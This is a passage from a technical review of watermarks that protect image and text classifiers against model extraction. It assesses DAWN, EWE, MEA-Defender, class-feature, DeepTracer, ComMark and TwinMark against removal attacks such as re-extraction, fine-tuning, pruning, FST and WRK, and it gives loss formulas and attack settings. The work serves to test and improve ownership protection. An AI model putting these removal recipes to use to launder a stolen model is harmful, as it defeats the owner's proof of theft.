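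A copy that carries DAWN's marks gives wrong labels to certain photographs and behaves normally on all others. In an appendix to the DAWN paper, Szyller and colleagues show how a thief can remove the marks. The thief sends new images to the first copy and trains a second copy on its answers. The new images include none of the marked ones, and no filter alters the first copy's answers, so the second copy is never trained on the wrong labels. These queries are free because the thief already owns the first copy. Alternatively, the thief can fine-tune the first copy, training it further on the new images until it stops giving the marked ones wrong labels.

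The researchers tried both attacks on copies of three large classifiers. The thief used KnockOff with 100,000 ImageNet pictures to make the first copy, and a different 100,000 for the second round.

| Protected model | Attack | Test accuracy of first copy | Test accuracy after attack | Marks still matched | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (98.4% accurate) | second copy | 97.7% | 97.3% | 9 of 51 | 2.5 in a million |
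| Traffic signs | fine-tuning | 97.7% | 97.2% | 4 of 51 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 (94.7% accurate) | second copy | 88.4% | 84.9% | 12 of 101 | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | fine-tuning | 88.4% | 84.9% | 17 of 101 | 2% |
| Caltech-256 (74.6% accurate) | second copy | 72.0% | 71.0% | 3 of 31 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Caltech-256 | fine-tuning | 72.0% | 70.8% | 7 of 31 | 3 in 100 billion |

The second copies matched 10% to 18% of the marks and were 1 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the protected models. On CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, most of that loss came from the first extraction.

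Whether the marks were gone depends on the standard of proof. The table's counts are calculated from the published percentages, and its last column uses DAWN's formula, which assumes a match rate of 1/*m* for *m* classes. All six results fall far below the 50% match rate that DAWN requires for a claim, and none comes near its 2⁻⁶⁴ standard. But five of the six would pass a test at 95% confidence, and the fine-tuned Caltech-256 copy would still be detectable in a search of a million customers' lists.

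How strongly these remnants indicate copying depends on the formula's assumption about how often an innocent model matches the marks. If an innocent model matched 10% of them, which may happen (see the previous section), it would match at least 9 of 51 about 6% of the time and at least 7 of 31 about 3% of the time.

An owner could also plant more marks. Suppose the traffic-sign API had altered 0.2% of its answers, giving the thief 200 marks, and the second copy had again matched 17.6% of them. Under the formula, the chance of 35 matches in 200 is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which would meet the 2⁻⁶⁴ standard against a single customer.

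#### Thieves with few images

The same attacks ruined the copies when the thief had little data. In that case, the thief used the PRADA attack on three smaller classifiers and had to split the real images between the two rounds.

| Protected model | Its test accuracy | First copy | Second copy | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.7% | 71.1% | 49.1% | 63.7% |
| Traffic signs | 91.5% | 50.7% | 29.5% | 42.1% |
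| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 45.7% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

Szyller and colleagues conclude from this that DAWN protects against thieves with limited data. However, the first copies were too poor to sell, partly because they were trained with only half the real images. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a thief who has enough data for one good copy but not for two.

The paper's conclusions also conflict. The appendix on removal concedes that DAWN can't stop a thief with unlimited natural images. A later appendix concludes that the watermark meets its goal of being unremovable because two successive extractions make the copy unusable, but the results for the three large classifiers contradict this.

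#### Pruning, filtering and discarding answers

Other attacks on DAWN worked less well. One was pruning, which set a random share of the copy's parameters to zero. When the thief zeroed half of them, the CIFAR-10 copy still matched 81% of its marks and was 86.5% accurate. Zeroing three quarters removed nearly all the marks but cut accuracy to 36.7%.

Removal worked better on the traffic-sign copy, where deleting half the parameters lowered watermark accuracy from 73% to 33% but test accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.4%. The copy would therefore escape detection under DAWN's fixed 50% threshold, despite strong evidence that it was stolen. Under the formula, the chance of an innocent model matching 17 of 51 marks is about 10⁻¹⁵.

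The thief can also look for marked answers before training the final copy. One method trains a trial network on all the answers and sorts the images into two groups by how they activate its last hidden layer. It relies on the mislabelled images gathering in the smaller group. DAWN's marked images don't, because each is a separate exception with its own pattern of activity. Discarding the smaller group removed 27% of the marked answers and 26% of the unmarked ones, about the same as discarding images at random.

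Randomly discarding answers lowers watermark accuracy if the thief throws away enough of them. Szyller and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the thief would need many more images and queries. Discarding also leaves more evidence than the watermark accuracy suggests. Suppose a thief sends a million images to the CIFAR-10 classifier and trains on a random tenth of the answers. At a marking rate of 0.109%, the owner holds 1,090 marks, and the copy learns roughly 109 of them. Counting chance matches, the copy returns about 207 of the owner's 1,090 labels, or 19%. An innocent model would return about 109, so the difference is nearly ten standard deviations.

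### The 2021 and 2022 surveys

Early evidence that watermarks could withstand removal came mostly from a few attacks chosen by their designers. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) tested eleven schemes against six known attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*. The original papers had tested ten of the schemes against at most three of these attacks, and the other, EWE, against five. In the new tests, each scheme failed against at least two. All eleven failed against attacks by a thief who knew how the scheme made its triggers but not which images the owner had used.

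Lee and colleagues gave the thief the marked network and half of the test images. A thief who has extracted a copy has the same control over that copy. But the two attacks that defeated every scheme without such knowledge leave the watermark in place. One detects the owner's test images so the thief's service can answer them differently, and the other adds a second watermark.

Lukas and colleagues presented a larger survey at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2022. It covers DAWN, EWE, the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, three kinds of trigger from Molloy and colleagues, and five other schemes. Three of those five put the watermark in the network's parameters or internal activity, so the owner can't check it through an API. The attacks altered the inputs to the marked network, modified the network, or trained a new one on its outputs.

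An attack counted as successful if it pushed watermark accuracy below a threshold that an unmarked model would exceed only 5% of the time, and if the resulting model was at most five percentage points less accurate than the marked one. The researchers set each threshold by testing 100 random trigger sets on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and 20 unmarked ImageNet networks. The owner and the thief could each choose their best settings in response to the other's.

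The first test is hard for a thief to pass. DAWN's threshold on CIFAR-10 was 16.4%, so the fine-tuned copy in the table above would have narrowly failed, with 17 matches in 101 (16.8%).

No scheme resisted every attack. The results for DAWN and EWE were:

| How the thief made the copy | DAWN, CIFAR-10 | DAWN, ImageNet | EWE, CIFAR-10 | EWE, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network design as the protected model | survived | removed | survived | survived |
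| Different network design | survived | removed | removed | survived |
| Starting from a pretrained network | survived | removed | removed | removed |
| Averaging answers to altered versions of each image | removed | removed | not tested | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, only the averaging attack described earlier removed DAWN's marks. On ImageNet, the marks disappeared even when the thief trained a copy in the ordinary way, probably because a network trained on 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes doesn't fit all its training labels and so never memorises most of the exceptions. DAWN's own experiments used at most 160,000 queries and 256 classes, which may have been too few to reveal this problem.

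EWE's watermark survived ordinary extraction, but a thief could remove it by starting from a network pretrained on other images. Lukas and colleagues suggest that EWE stores its watermark in low-level features, such as responses to simple patterns. A new network has to learn such features from the API's answers and may learn the watermark with them, whereas a pretrained network already has such features. Many thieves would start from a pretrained network anyway, since it needs less data and computing time. On ImageNet, the attack took 23 hours and about $10 of rented computing, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training a model from scratch.

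EWE was still one of the harder watermarks to remove. On ImageNet, no attack that only modified the marked network succeeded, and the best successful attack lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, more than the best attack on any other scheme. EWE may have gained some of that resistance by damaging the owner's model, because the researchers noticed that embedding it can leave a network unable to recognize a whole class. With 1,000 classes, losing one lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

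The survey reports that starting from a pretrained network removed all eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10, but its detailed results show that DAWN survived this attack. It also reports that adding label smoothing, which trains the copy to be less confident, removed all eleven on both datasets. For DAWN, the thief had to make a copy before modifying it, and the researchers made that copy with the averaging attack, which removes the marks by itself. This may explain the discrepancy, and it means the combined attack's success against DAWN on CIFAR-10 shows little about label smoothing.

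### An attack on the boundary around the triggers

MEA-Defender and margin-based watermarking came after these surveys. In November 2025, Xiao and colleagues tested both, along with EWE and the faint-pattern backdoor Blend, against eight existing removal methods and a new one, WRK (Watermark Removal attacK).

WRK relies on the fact that owners usually make triggers by altering an ordinary image and giving it a different label. The network must therefore have a class boundary between the original and the altered version. A thief doesn't know what the alteration looks like, but can disrupt the area around ordinary images where such a boundary must lie.

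In the EWE example described earlier, the model labels a 50 km/h sign with a white square "80 km/h". To try to remove this watermark, the thief strongly distorts some plain signs, each in a direction that confuses the copy. The thief gives the distorted pictures random labels, such as "stop" or "deer warning", and trains the copy on them together with correctly labelled plain signs. The copy still labels plain signs as before but no longer labels heavily altered ones consistently. Signs with white squares may be affected too, although the thief has never seen one.

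Ordinary adversarial training has a much weaker effect because it makes small changes to the inputs and keeps their true labels. The decision boundary then moves only slightly, so a trigger further from it can keep its false label.

WRK also resets the copy's last layer, which turns internal features into class scores, and discourages it from returning to its old state. The complete loss is

total loss = *L*(plain and distorted images) + α · ⟨θ, θ₀⟩

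where θ₀ holds the last layer's old parameters, θ holds the new ones, and ⟨θ, θ₀⟩ is the sum of their products, position by position. This sum is large when the new layer resembles the old one, so training pushes the two apart. The aim is to break the link between the watermark's features and the owner's label.

The thief in the CIFAR-10 tests had 5% of the owner's training data, or 2,500 labelled images. The researchers applied WRK both to the protected models and to copies of them.

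| Scheme | Watermark accuracy of unmarked model | Protected model: watermark accuracy | Protected model: test accuracy | Copy: watermark accuracy | Copy: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 17.5% | 99.9% → 8.8% | 92.0% → 91.4% | 99.7% → 5.9% | 89.2% → 88.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 1.0% | 96.5% → 7.6% | 85.9% → 85.5% | 99.2% → 4.8% | 82.2% → 81.4% |
| Margin-based | 10% | 100% → 4% | 73.8% → 82.5% | 10% → 2% | 71.3% → 71.1% |
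| Blend | 1.5% | 99.9% → 9.8% | 93.6% → 92.4% | 39.4% → 2.8% | 90.0% → 88.8% |

On the protected model, the attack lowered EWE's watermark accuracy by 91 percentage points and test accuracy by about 0.5 points. On the larger photographs of ImageNette, where the thief had 10% of the training data, it reduced watermark accuracy from nearly 100% to 10.6% for EWE and from 79.5% to 3.6% for MEA-Defender. Test accuracy fell by 2.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

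The margin-based result adds little, because extraction alone had already erased that watermark from the copy. The protected model's gain in accuracy came from the data augmentation mentioned earlier. This test doesn't show what WRK would do to the stronger margin-based watermarks that Kim and colleagues found in their copies.

#### Was a new attack necessary?

Xiao and colleagues argue that WRK is needed because none of the eight older methods removed every watermark from the protected models. On stolen copies, which matter more here, one older method did almost as well as WRK. The table shows the watermark accuracy left after WRK or one of five older methods was applied.

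| Method | What it does | EWE, protected model | EWE, copy | MEA-Defender, protected model | MEA-Defender, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | reconstructs the trigger, then trains it away | found no trigger | 96.7% | 47.7% | 75.5% |
| BTI-DBF | reconstructs the trigger by another method | 12.7% | 10.2% | 32.2% | 20.4% |
| Fine-pruning | deletes neurons that ordinary images rarely activate | 100% | 81.7% | 89.5% | 62.1% |
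| SEAM | makes the network forget through further training | 22.9% | 10.2% | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| FST | pushes the last layer away from its old state | 23.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| WRK | disrupts the boundary and changes the last layer | 8.8% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

FST, a 2023 method, removed as much of both watermarks from the copies as WRK did, though it reduced their accuracy by 1.3 to 1.6 points more. A thief could therefore have removed EWE from a copy before WRK existed. WRK's clearest advantage on copies was against Blend, where it left 2.8% and FST left 14.2%.

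WRK borrows its last-layer step from FST. Testing its two steps separately shows which one matters for each watermark. Disrupting the boundary alone reduced EWE on the protected model to 12.3% but left MEA-Defender at 72.2%, while changing the last layer alone reduced MEA-Defender to 6.8%. The boundary explanation therefore fits EWE, whose trigger is a small patch on an ordinary image. It doesn't account for the removal of MEA-Defender, whose triggers combine two photographs and are probably too far from either one for the distortions to reach.

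#### Evidence that remained

The paper's figures show that WRK brought only EWE and the margin-based design below the level of an unmarked model, although the paper states that it did so for every watermark. MEA-Defender's protected model still matched 7.6% of the triggers, compared with 1.0% for an unmarked model, and Blend's matched 9.8%, compared with 1.5%. The copies were closer to the baseline but still above it.

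This gap could be enough for a claim of copying. If the owner tests 100 triggers, the cleaned MEA-Defender copy would match about five. An innocent model that matches 1% of triggers would have roughly a 1 in 300 chance of doing the same. With 1,000 triggers, the copy would match about 48, and the innocent model's chance of doing so would be near 10⁻¹⁸ if matches are independent. Both results fall below Lv and colleagues' 30% threshold, so their test would not flag the copy.

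The true probabilities would be less extreme because all the triggers combine the same two classes and have the same target label, so their matches aren't independent. WRK might also raise the match rate of a model that wasn't stolen, since it involves training on random labels. The owner would have to apply WRK to several unmarked models and measure their match rates before accusing anyone.

#### DAWN was not in the test

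Xiao and colleagues did not test WRK on DAWN. DAWN's marked images are ordinary queries with wrong labels, so there is no altered version and no boundary of the kind WRK looks for. That might help DAWN's marks survive, but WRK also trains the copy further on correctly labelled images. Szyller and colleagues' fine-tuning tests suggest that further training alone weakens the marks, although those tests used 100,000 images and WRK used 2,500.

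### Would a thief have the data?

Szyller and colleagues argue that a thief's main limitation is access to relevant images, such as medical scans. They add that a highly specialised classifier may not give useful answers to random photographs. If so, a thief might have enough relevant images for one extraction but none left for a second.

This argument is weak when the protected model recognises everyday objects or signs. The thieves who removed DAWN's marks from the three large copies used 200,000 pictures from ImageNet, a well-known public dataset. They didn't need photographs of traffic signs to make a second traffic-sign copy that was 97.3% accurate. The paper describes this thief as having "unlimited access to natural data", which here meant little more than downloading ImageNet.

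The survey by Lukas and colleagues also supports the argument. When their thief trained a copy from scratch on unrelated photographs, nearly all the watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet copy was too inaccurate to count as a successful theft. Lukas and colleagues concluded that removing a watermark requires images from the task itself. The thief in DAWN's tests probably removed the watermark without such images because each copy started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and because the second round copied a model that no longer altered its answers.

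The number of task images a thief needs varies widely. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues found that a successful extraction from scratch took about 20,000 unlabelled images, four times as many as with a pretrained network. On ImageNet, it took at least 500,000 with or without pretraining. Few thieves could collect that many relevant images for a specialised task.

WRK needs less labelled data to remove EWE and MEA-Defender, since 2,500 images were enough on CIFAR-10. A single clinic might hold that many scans, and the thief could probably get the labels from the API, whose answers to ordinary images are mostly right. However, both studies took the thief's task images from the owner's training set. A real thief would have to use similar images from elsewhere, which might work less well.

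A shortage of data also makes the model harder to steal. In the tests where DAWN's marks couldn't be removed without ruining the copy, the first copy was already wrong on 29% to 54% of test images. A thief with enough data to make a copy worth selling will often have a few thousand images left for removing the marks. The defence is strongest when the thief can query the API with someone else's private data but can't keep enough of it to remove the marks afterwards.

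Without the trigger set, the thief also can't measure watermark accuracy, and so can't tell whether an attack has worked. WRK is sensitive to its settings. With distortions a third as strong as those in the main test, EWE kept between 31% and 91% of its watermark accuracy. Stronger distortions removed more of EWE's watermark, but they lowered the copy's accuracy by two to four points and made the results for MEA-Defender erratic.

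A thief can partly solve this by practicing on their own classifier. The watermark designs are public, so the thief can train a classifier with an EWE watermark, copy it, and adjust the attack until the triggers they chose stop working on the copy. The same settings may then work on the stolen copy, even though the original model's owner used a different patch and different classes.

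## Have later designs withstood these removal attacks?

Xiao and colleagues published WRK together with the class-feature watermark, which was meant to resist it. After WRK, extracted copies with this watermark still scored 65% to 89% on its test, while copies with EWE, MEA-Defender or Blend scored 16% to 22% by the same measure. However, all the tests so far appear to come from the designers, and the other recent designs have not been tested against WRK.

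### Triggers without an ordinary twin

WRK relies on a class boundary between an ordinary image and its altered version. A class-feature watermark avoids creating this boundary by using unaltered images from outside the task. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the owner takes 150 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10's and gives them all the same label.

The paper calls this collection a synthetic class, but the triggers share a label with an existing class, which in the CIFAR-10 example is class 0, "airplane". A marked classifier might therefore label tulips, lamps and clocks as airplanes. A picture of a tulip is not an altered version of any picture in the task, so there is no boundary of the usual kind for WRK to disrupt. Honest customers also lose little, because a classifier with no class for tulips can't label one correctly anyway.

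An independently trained model should scatter these pictures over many classes, and the owner can use an unmarked model to select pictures that scatter this way. The owner must also avoid pictures too unlike the task's data, because an unmarked model may put most of them in one class, as may have happened with the house numbers described earlier. Xiao and colleagues measure how similar the two collections are on a scale from 0 to 1 and allow a claim only if the similarity exceeds 0.98.

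### The two added losses

The owner trains the classifier on the ordinary data and the triggers together, and then fine-tunes it with

total loss = *L*(main) − λ₁ · RepS + λ₂ · CD²

*L*(main) keeps the ordinary answers close to those from the first stage and preserves the triggers' label. The other two terms help the watermark survive extraction and removal.

RepS, short for representation similarity, is the cosine similarity loss compared earlier with the soft nearest neighbour loss. It raises the researchers' measure of entanglement. With *a*ₗ for the triggers' average representation at layer *l* and *b*ₗ for that of ordinary inputs, the measure is

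entanglement = lowest value over all layers of |*a*ₗ · *b*ₗ| / (‖*a*ₗ‖ ‖*b*ₗ‖)

The measure takes the lowest value because one layer where the two averages point in unrelated directions may be enough to stop the watermark from reaching the copy. RepS sums the same ratio over the layers from a chosen middle layer to the last.

CD², short for "change of distance under distortion", keeps the triggers close together when a thief trains the copy. Suppose the last layer computes a class score *h*(*x*) · θ, where *h*(*x*) is the input's representation and θ is a list of parameters. If extraction changes θ by Δθ, the gap between the scores of two triggers changes by

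(*h*(*x*ᵢ) − *h*(*x*ⱼ)) · Δθ

The thief trains on queries that resemble ordinary inputs, so Δθ lies mostly along the directions in which ordinary representations vary. If Δθ is (3, 0), two triggers whose representations differ by (2, 0.1) drift apart by 6, but two that differ by (0.1, 2) drift apart by only 0.3. The loss therefore shrinks the differences that matter:

CD² = average over pairs of triggers of |(*h*(*x*ᵢ) − *h*(*x*ⱼ)) *V*|

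where *V* contains the main directions of variation in the ordinary data.

The derivation treats the copy as a slightly changed version of the protected model, although a thief usually trains a new network. Xiao and colleagues compared the main directions in the two models. In most settings, more than 80% of the cosine similarities were above 0.6, which only partly supports the approximation.

On CIFAR-10, adding CD² to RepS reduced the spread of the triggers' representations in the copy by two thirds, but the copy's score was 94% with or without it. Any benefit from CD² must therefore come during removal.

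### Does counting a second label cause false accusations?

A removal attack can push the triggers into another class while leaving them close together. In one test on CIFAR-10, WRK cut the share of triggers with the owner's label from 100% to 19.6%, yet their representations still formed a cluster. The test for a class-feature watermark therefore adds two shares:

score = share labelled "airplane" + share labelled "cat"

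Xiao and colleagues found that they could predict the second label, which tends to be the class whose representations vary in the direction most nearly opposite to that of the watermark's class. They advise owners to choose a watermark label for which only one other class fits this description. An owner should also register both labels in advance, because picking the second after seeing the suspect's answers would make accidental high scores more likely.

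If an innocent model answers at random, counting two labels as matches doubles its expected score, from 10% to 20% with ten classes. The unmarked models in the tests scored between 7% and 15%, so the selection of triggers seems to keep accidental matches low. The lowest score among the attacked copies was 64.67%, or about 97 of 150 triggers, on a task with 20 classes. If an innocent model had an independent 10% chance of matching each trigger, the probability of a score that high would be below 10⁻⁵⁷.

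But the matches aren't independent, because those 150 triggers came from only four ImageNet classes. In the extreme case, an innocent model might give all pictures of one class the same randomly chosen label. It would then need to match on three of the four classes to pass, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,100 with one label and 1 in 270 with two. The selection step should exclude pictures that behave this way, but an owner who quoted the smaller probability to a judge would badly overstate the evidence.

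### Results on images, text and sound

The tests covered three image tasks, a text task (sorting encyclopaedia entries from DBPedia) and a sound task (recognising spoken commands). For the text task, a language model wrote 300 triggers in DBPedia's style about unrelated subjects. The thief used two extraction attacks, MExMI and ActiveThief, and then applied WRK. The last three columns give the two-label score.

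| Task | Accuracy lost by protected model | Unmarked model | Copies before removal | Copies after WRK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 points | 12.0% | 88–94% | 75–79% |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.4 points | 6.7% | 81–85% | 65–71% |
| ImageNette | 2.7 points | 11.4% | 83–87% | 73–77% |
| DBPedia | 0.1 points | 15.4% | 94–97% | 81–89% |
| Speech Commands | 0.3 points | 8.7% | 94–95% | 79–82% |

The abstract of Xiao and colleagues' conference paper gives 70.15% as the minimum after both attacks, but the detailed results include a lower score of 64.67%, for the CIFAR-20 copy made with ActiveThief. The difference hardly affects an owner's claim, because an unmarked model scored 6.7% on the same task.

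The watermark doesn't depend on the second label either. When only the owner's label was counted, copies still matched 56% to 73% of the triggers after WRK. On CIFAR-10, two-label scores stayed at 73% or more after nine other removal methods, including FST, which had removed EWE and MEA-Defender from copies. Two anomaly detectors also detected the triggers poorly. The better one scored 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

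The thief's queries may have helped the watermark survive. In the CIFAR-10 test, the thief had 2,500 pictures from the task and sent 25,000 queries, so most queries must have been ImageNet photographs. The answers to these would show how the protected model treats pictures from outside its task, where the watermark lies. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, copies made from hard labels lost all their out-of-task triggers, and the paper describes that loss as a structural property of such watermarks. A thief with enough task images to avoid using ImageNet might remove more of a class-feature watermark during extraction.

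A thief who knows the design could also adapt WRK to it. The thief could randomly label photographs of many unrelated things instead of distorted task images, then train the copy on those photographs and correctly labelled task images. This might scatter the triggers, and errors on the unrelated photographs would matter little because the copy was never meant to classify them. None of the ten removal methods tested does this.

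### DeepTracer's four-part pictures

*DeepTracer* uses the opposite kind of trigger from the class-feature watermark, which appeared at the same conference. Each trigger is a single image made of four pictures from different classes in the task, each shrunk to a quarter of its size. Like Lv and colleagues' triggers, these are meant to resemble the task's own data.

1. The owner sorts the task's classes into four groups with similar features and takes the most typical class from each. The triggers then cover much of what the network has to learn.
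2. The target label is the class that an unmarked model considers least likely for these combinations.
3. During training, an added loss pulls every input towards the average representation of its labelled class and pushes it away from the averages of the others. The triggers therefore end up among genuine members of the target class.
4. The owner makes a practice copy and keeps the triggers that work on both it and the protected model but not on an unmarked model. The 2,000 on which the practice copy is most confident become the trigger set.

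On CIFAR-10, copies matched 82% of the triggers without the added loss, so the four-part pictures account for most of the matches. The added loss raised the rate to 95%, and the filtering in step 4 raised it to 99%. Choosing the four classes at random lowered the 95% to 85%.

### ComMark's compressed pictures

The trigger in Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ComMark*, is image compression. The owner splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each into 64 numbers that describe patterns from coarse to fine. Each number *F* becomes

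round(*F* / *Q*) · *Q*

where *Q* is larger for finer patterns. With the standard table for brightness and the paper's quality setting of 90, *Q* is 3.2 for the coarsest pattern and 19.8 for the finest. A value of 9 becomes 9.6 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the picture loses fine detail that people barely notice. The owner gives the compressed pictures one target label and trains the classifier on them. Half of the training data also goes through ten other alterations, such as cropping and blurring, so that the classifier learns to respond only to this kind of compression.

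This is close to what happens when someone saves a JPEG, so a customer who sends a JPEG of the right size and quality might trigger the watermark by accident. The main test of accidental triggering used ten alterations, but JPEG compression was not one of them. Two other compression formats were included, and for these up to 19% of images received the target label.

### Hard labels and removal tests for both designs

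Both papers tested copies made from hard labels, which had defeated MEA-Defender in its designers' own tests. JBDA, one of the attacks in the table, starts from a few real images and alters them, as the PRADA attack does.

| Design | Task | Accuracy of protected model | Attack | Accuracy of copy | Watermark accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTracer | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | KnockOff | 67.0% | 74.7% |
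| DeepTracer | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | JBDA | 58.0% | 77.1% |
| DeepTracer | CIFAR-100 | 50.7% | KnockOff | 34.2% | 100% |
| DeepTracer | CIFAR-100 | 50.7% | JBDA | 14.1% | 31.5% |
| ComMark | CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | KnockOff | 53.8% | 94.5% |
| ComMark | CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | KnockOff | 30.8% | 98.6% |
| ComMark | Traffic signs | 94.1% | KnockOff | 3.7% | 100% |

DeepTracer's CIFAR-10 results are more useful because those copies work reasonably well. In the same KnockOff test, MEA-Defender kept 36%. ComMark's traffic-sign result provides no useful evidence, because a copy that gave every picture the target label would also have a watermark accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of a few per cent.

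Neither DeepTracer nor ComMark has been tested against the attacks that removed earlier watermarks. DeepTracer's removal tests cover further training, pruning, transfer to another task and rounding of the copy's parameters. The watermark survived rounding until the copy stopped working. On CIFAR-10, ComMark's watermark accuracy was 98% after further training and above 95% after an attack that pruned 90% of the parameters. But MEA-Defender's designers also reported that it survived such methods, and FST and WRK later removed it. DeepTracer's triggers are combinations similar to MEA-Defender's, so FST is the obvious attack to test it against.

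ComMark may be more exposed. Its triggers are altered versions of ordinary pictures, and the published similarity scores imply that a typical pixel changes by only about two brightness levels out of 255, so the boundary WRK targets must lie very close to the ordinary picture. Even the small changes used in standard adversarial training might remove this watermark.

### Designs from 2026

Not all watermarks proposed in 2026 have been tested against extraction. *SEW* (2026) aims to strengthen watermarks against thieves who have the model's parameters. It omits extraction from its evaluation because modifying an openly available model takes fewer resources than extracting one, so its results don't show whether the watermark would carry over to a copy made through an API. Mei and colleagues, whose simulated extraction attack was described earlier, include a second extraction among the attacks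 a watermark must survive.

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, September 2026) presents TwinMark, which hides a secret 64-bit string in the scores behind the API's probabilities. The API adds to each reply a small pattern that depends on the key and the predicted class. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it ordinary labelled images, averages its scores for each class and decodes the bits. A model not copied from the API should match each bit with probability 1/2, so DAWN's binomial formula applies with 1/2 in place of 1/*m*.

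On CIFAR-100, copies trained on the predicted probabilities matched about 57 of the 64 bits. A model that was not a copy would match that many with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The test detected all ten copies and none of ten unmarked models. The protected model lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. The same researchers also tested Charette and colleagues' cosine watermark, which they detected in nine of ten protected models but in none of the copies.

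Four of five removal attacks erased TwinMark from the scores of all ten copies, but they also lowered the copies' accuracy by 12 to 19 points. Karim and colleagues warn that this doesn't show removal must greatly reduce accuracy, because the attacks harmed unmarked copies just as much. A thief who used better attack settings might lose much less accuracy. TwinMark doesn't cover APIs that return only the predicted label.

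TwinMark has a limited mathematical guarantee. If a copy's outputs on the owner's test images are close enough to the protected model's, certain bits of its watermark must be correct. A second version of the watermark, for services that return a network's internal features, met this condition for 50 to 60 of the 64 bits. The version for class scores met it for none, although the ordinary test still found the watermark. Even where the guarantee holds, it explains why a particular copy carries the watermark but doesn't rule out removal by another method.

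### Can any watermark be unremovable?

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, study this as a game between an owner who plants a watermark and a thief who tries to remove it. They prove that every learning task in their framework allows at least one of the three things defined below, where ε is the error rate of a good classifier.

- **A watermark.** The owner produces a classifier with error at most ε and some test inputs. A thief who has this classifier and limited computing power gets more than 2ε of the test inputs wrong and can't tell them from ordinary ones. Someone who trains a model independently, with the owner's resources, can keep the error to 2ε.
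- **An adversarial defence.** A defender trains an accurate classifier and can also recognise attacks. Any set of inputs from an attacker either causes an error of at most 7ε or raises an alarm, while ordinary inputs almost never raise one.
- **A transferable attack.** An attacker can make inputs that look ordinary but cause an error above 2ε in every model that a defender with the given resources can produce, including models trained independently.

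The proof uses a finite zero-sum game between an owner, who can choose any watermarking program of a given size, and a remover, who can choose any removal program. Both sides therefore have a best mixed strategy. If the remover does well enough under these strategies, the remover's program can serve as a defence. Otherwise the owner has inputs that the remover can neither answer correctly nor recognise. These inputs are a watermark if an independently trained model can answer them correctly, and a transferable attack if it can't.

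Liu and colleagues' fabricated triggers, which also fooled innocent models, are a practical example of the last case.

A thief with the owner's data and computing power can always escape a watermark by training a new model from scratch, because a fair test must not flag a model trained independently. A watermark can therefore be unremovable only for thieves with fewer resources than the owner.

The theorem's own limit is much stricter. If learning the task takes a program of size *S*, measured roughly in elementary operations, the watermark needs to resist only thieves whose programs are much smaller than √*S* / log *S*. For a task that takes 10¹² operations to learn, this limit is far below a million operations, too few to train a useful copy by ordinary extraction. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee protection from the thieves in this field's experiments, who all had enough computing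 power to train a network.

The theorem's other assumptions also differ from those of an API watermark. The thief receives the classifier itself, which is more than an API customer gets. There are only two classes, whereas most of the tests here used ten or more. The test inputs must look like ordinary data, which excludes white squares and probably pictures of tulips. A scheme that breaks this rule might still work against real thieves, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't establish which of the three possibilities holds for a given task, such as classifying traffic signs. Strictly, the result holds only for some input sizes, not every large one.

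Głuch and colleagues give examples of each possibility. Their transferable attack uses a task in which half the inputs are encrypted. The attacker encrypts inputs that lie close to the class boundary, and the defender can't tell that these inputs are unusually hard. Głuch and colleagues also prove that any task with a transferable attack must contain a kind of cryptographic hardness, so simple tasks don't allow one.

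For tasks with a bounded VC dimension, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The VC dimension measures the complexity of a set of classification rules as the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Some of these tasks also allow a watermark, because the two guarantees assume different resources. In the paper's example with VC dimension *d* and error rate ε, the owner needs on the order of *d*/ε operations, and the watermark resists thieves who use up to *d*/100. If *d* is one million and ε is 1%, the owner needs roughly 100 million operations and the watermark resists thieves who use up to 10,000.
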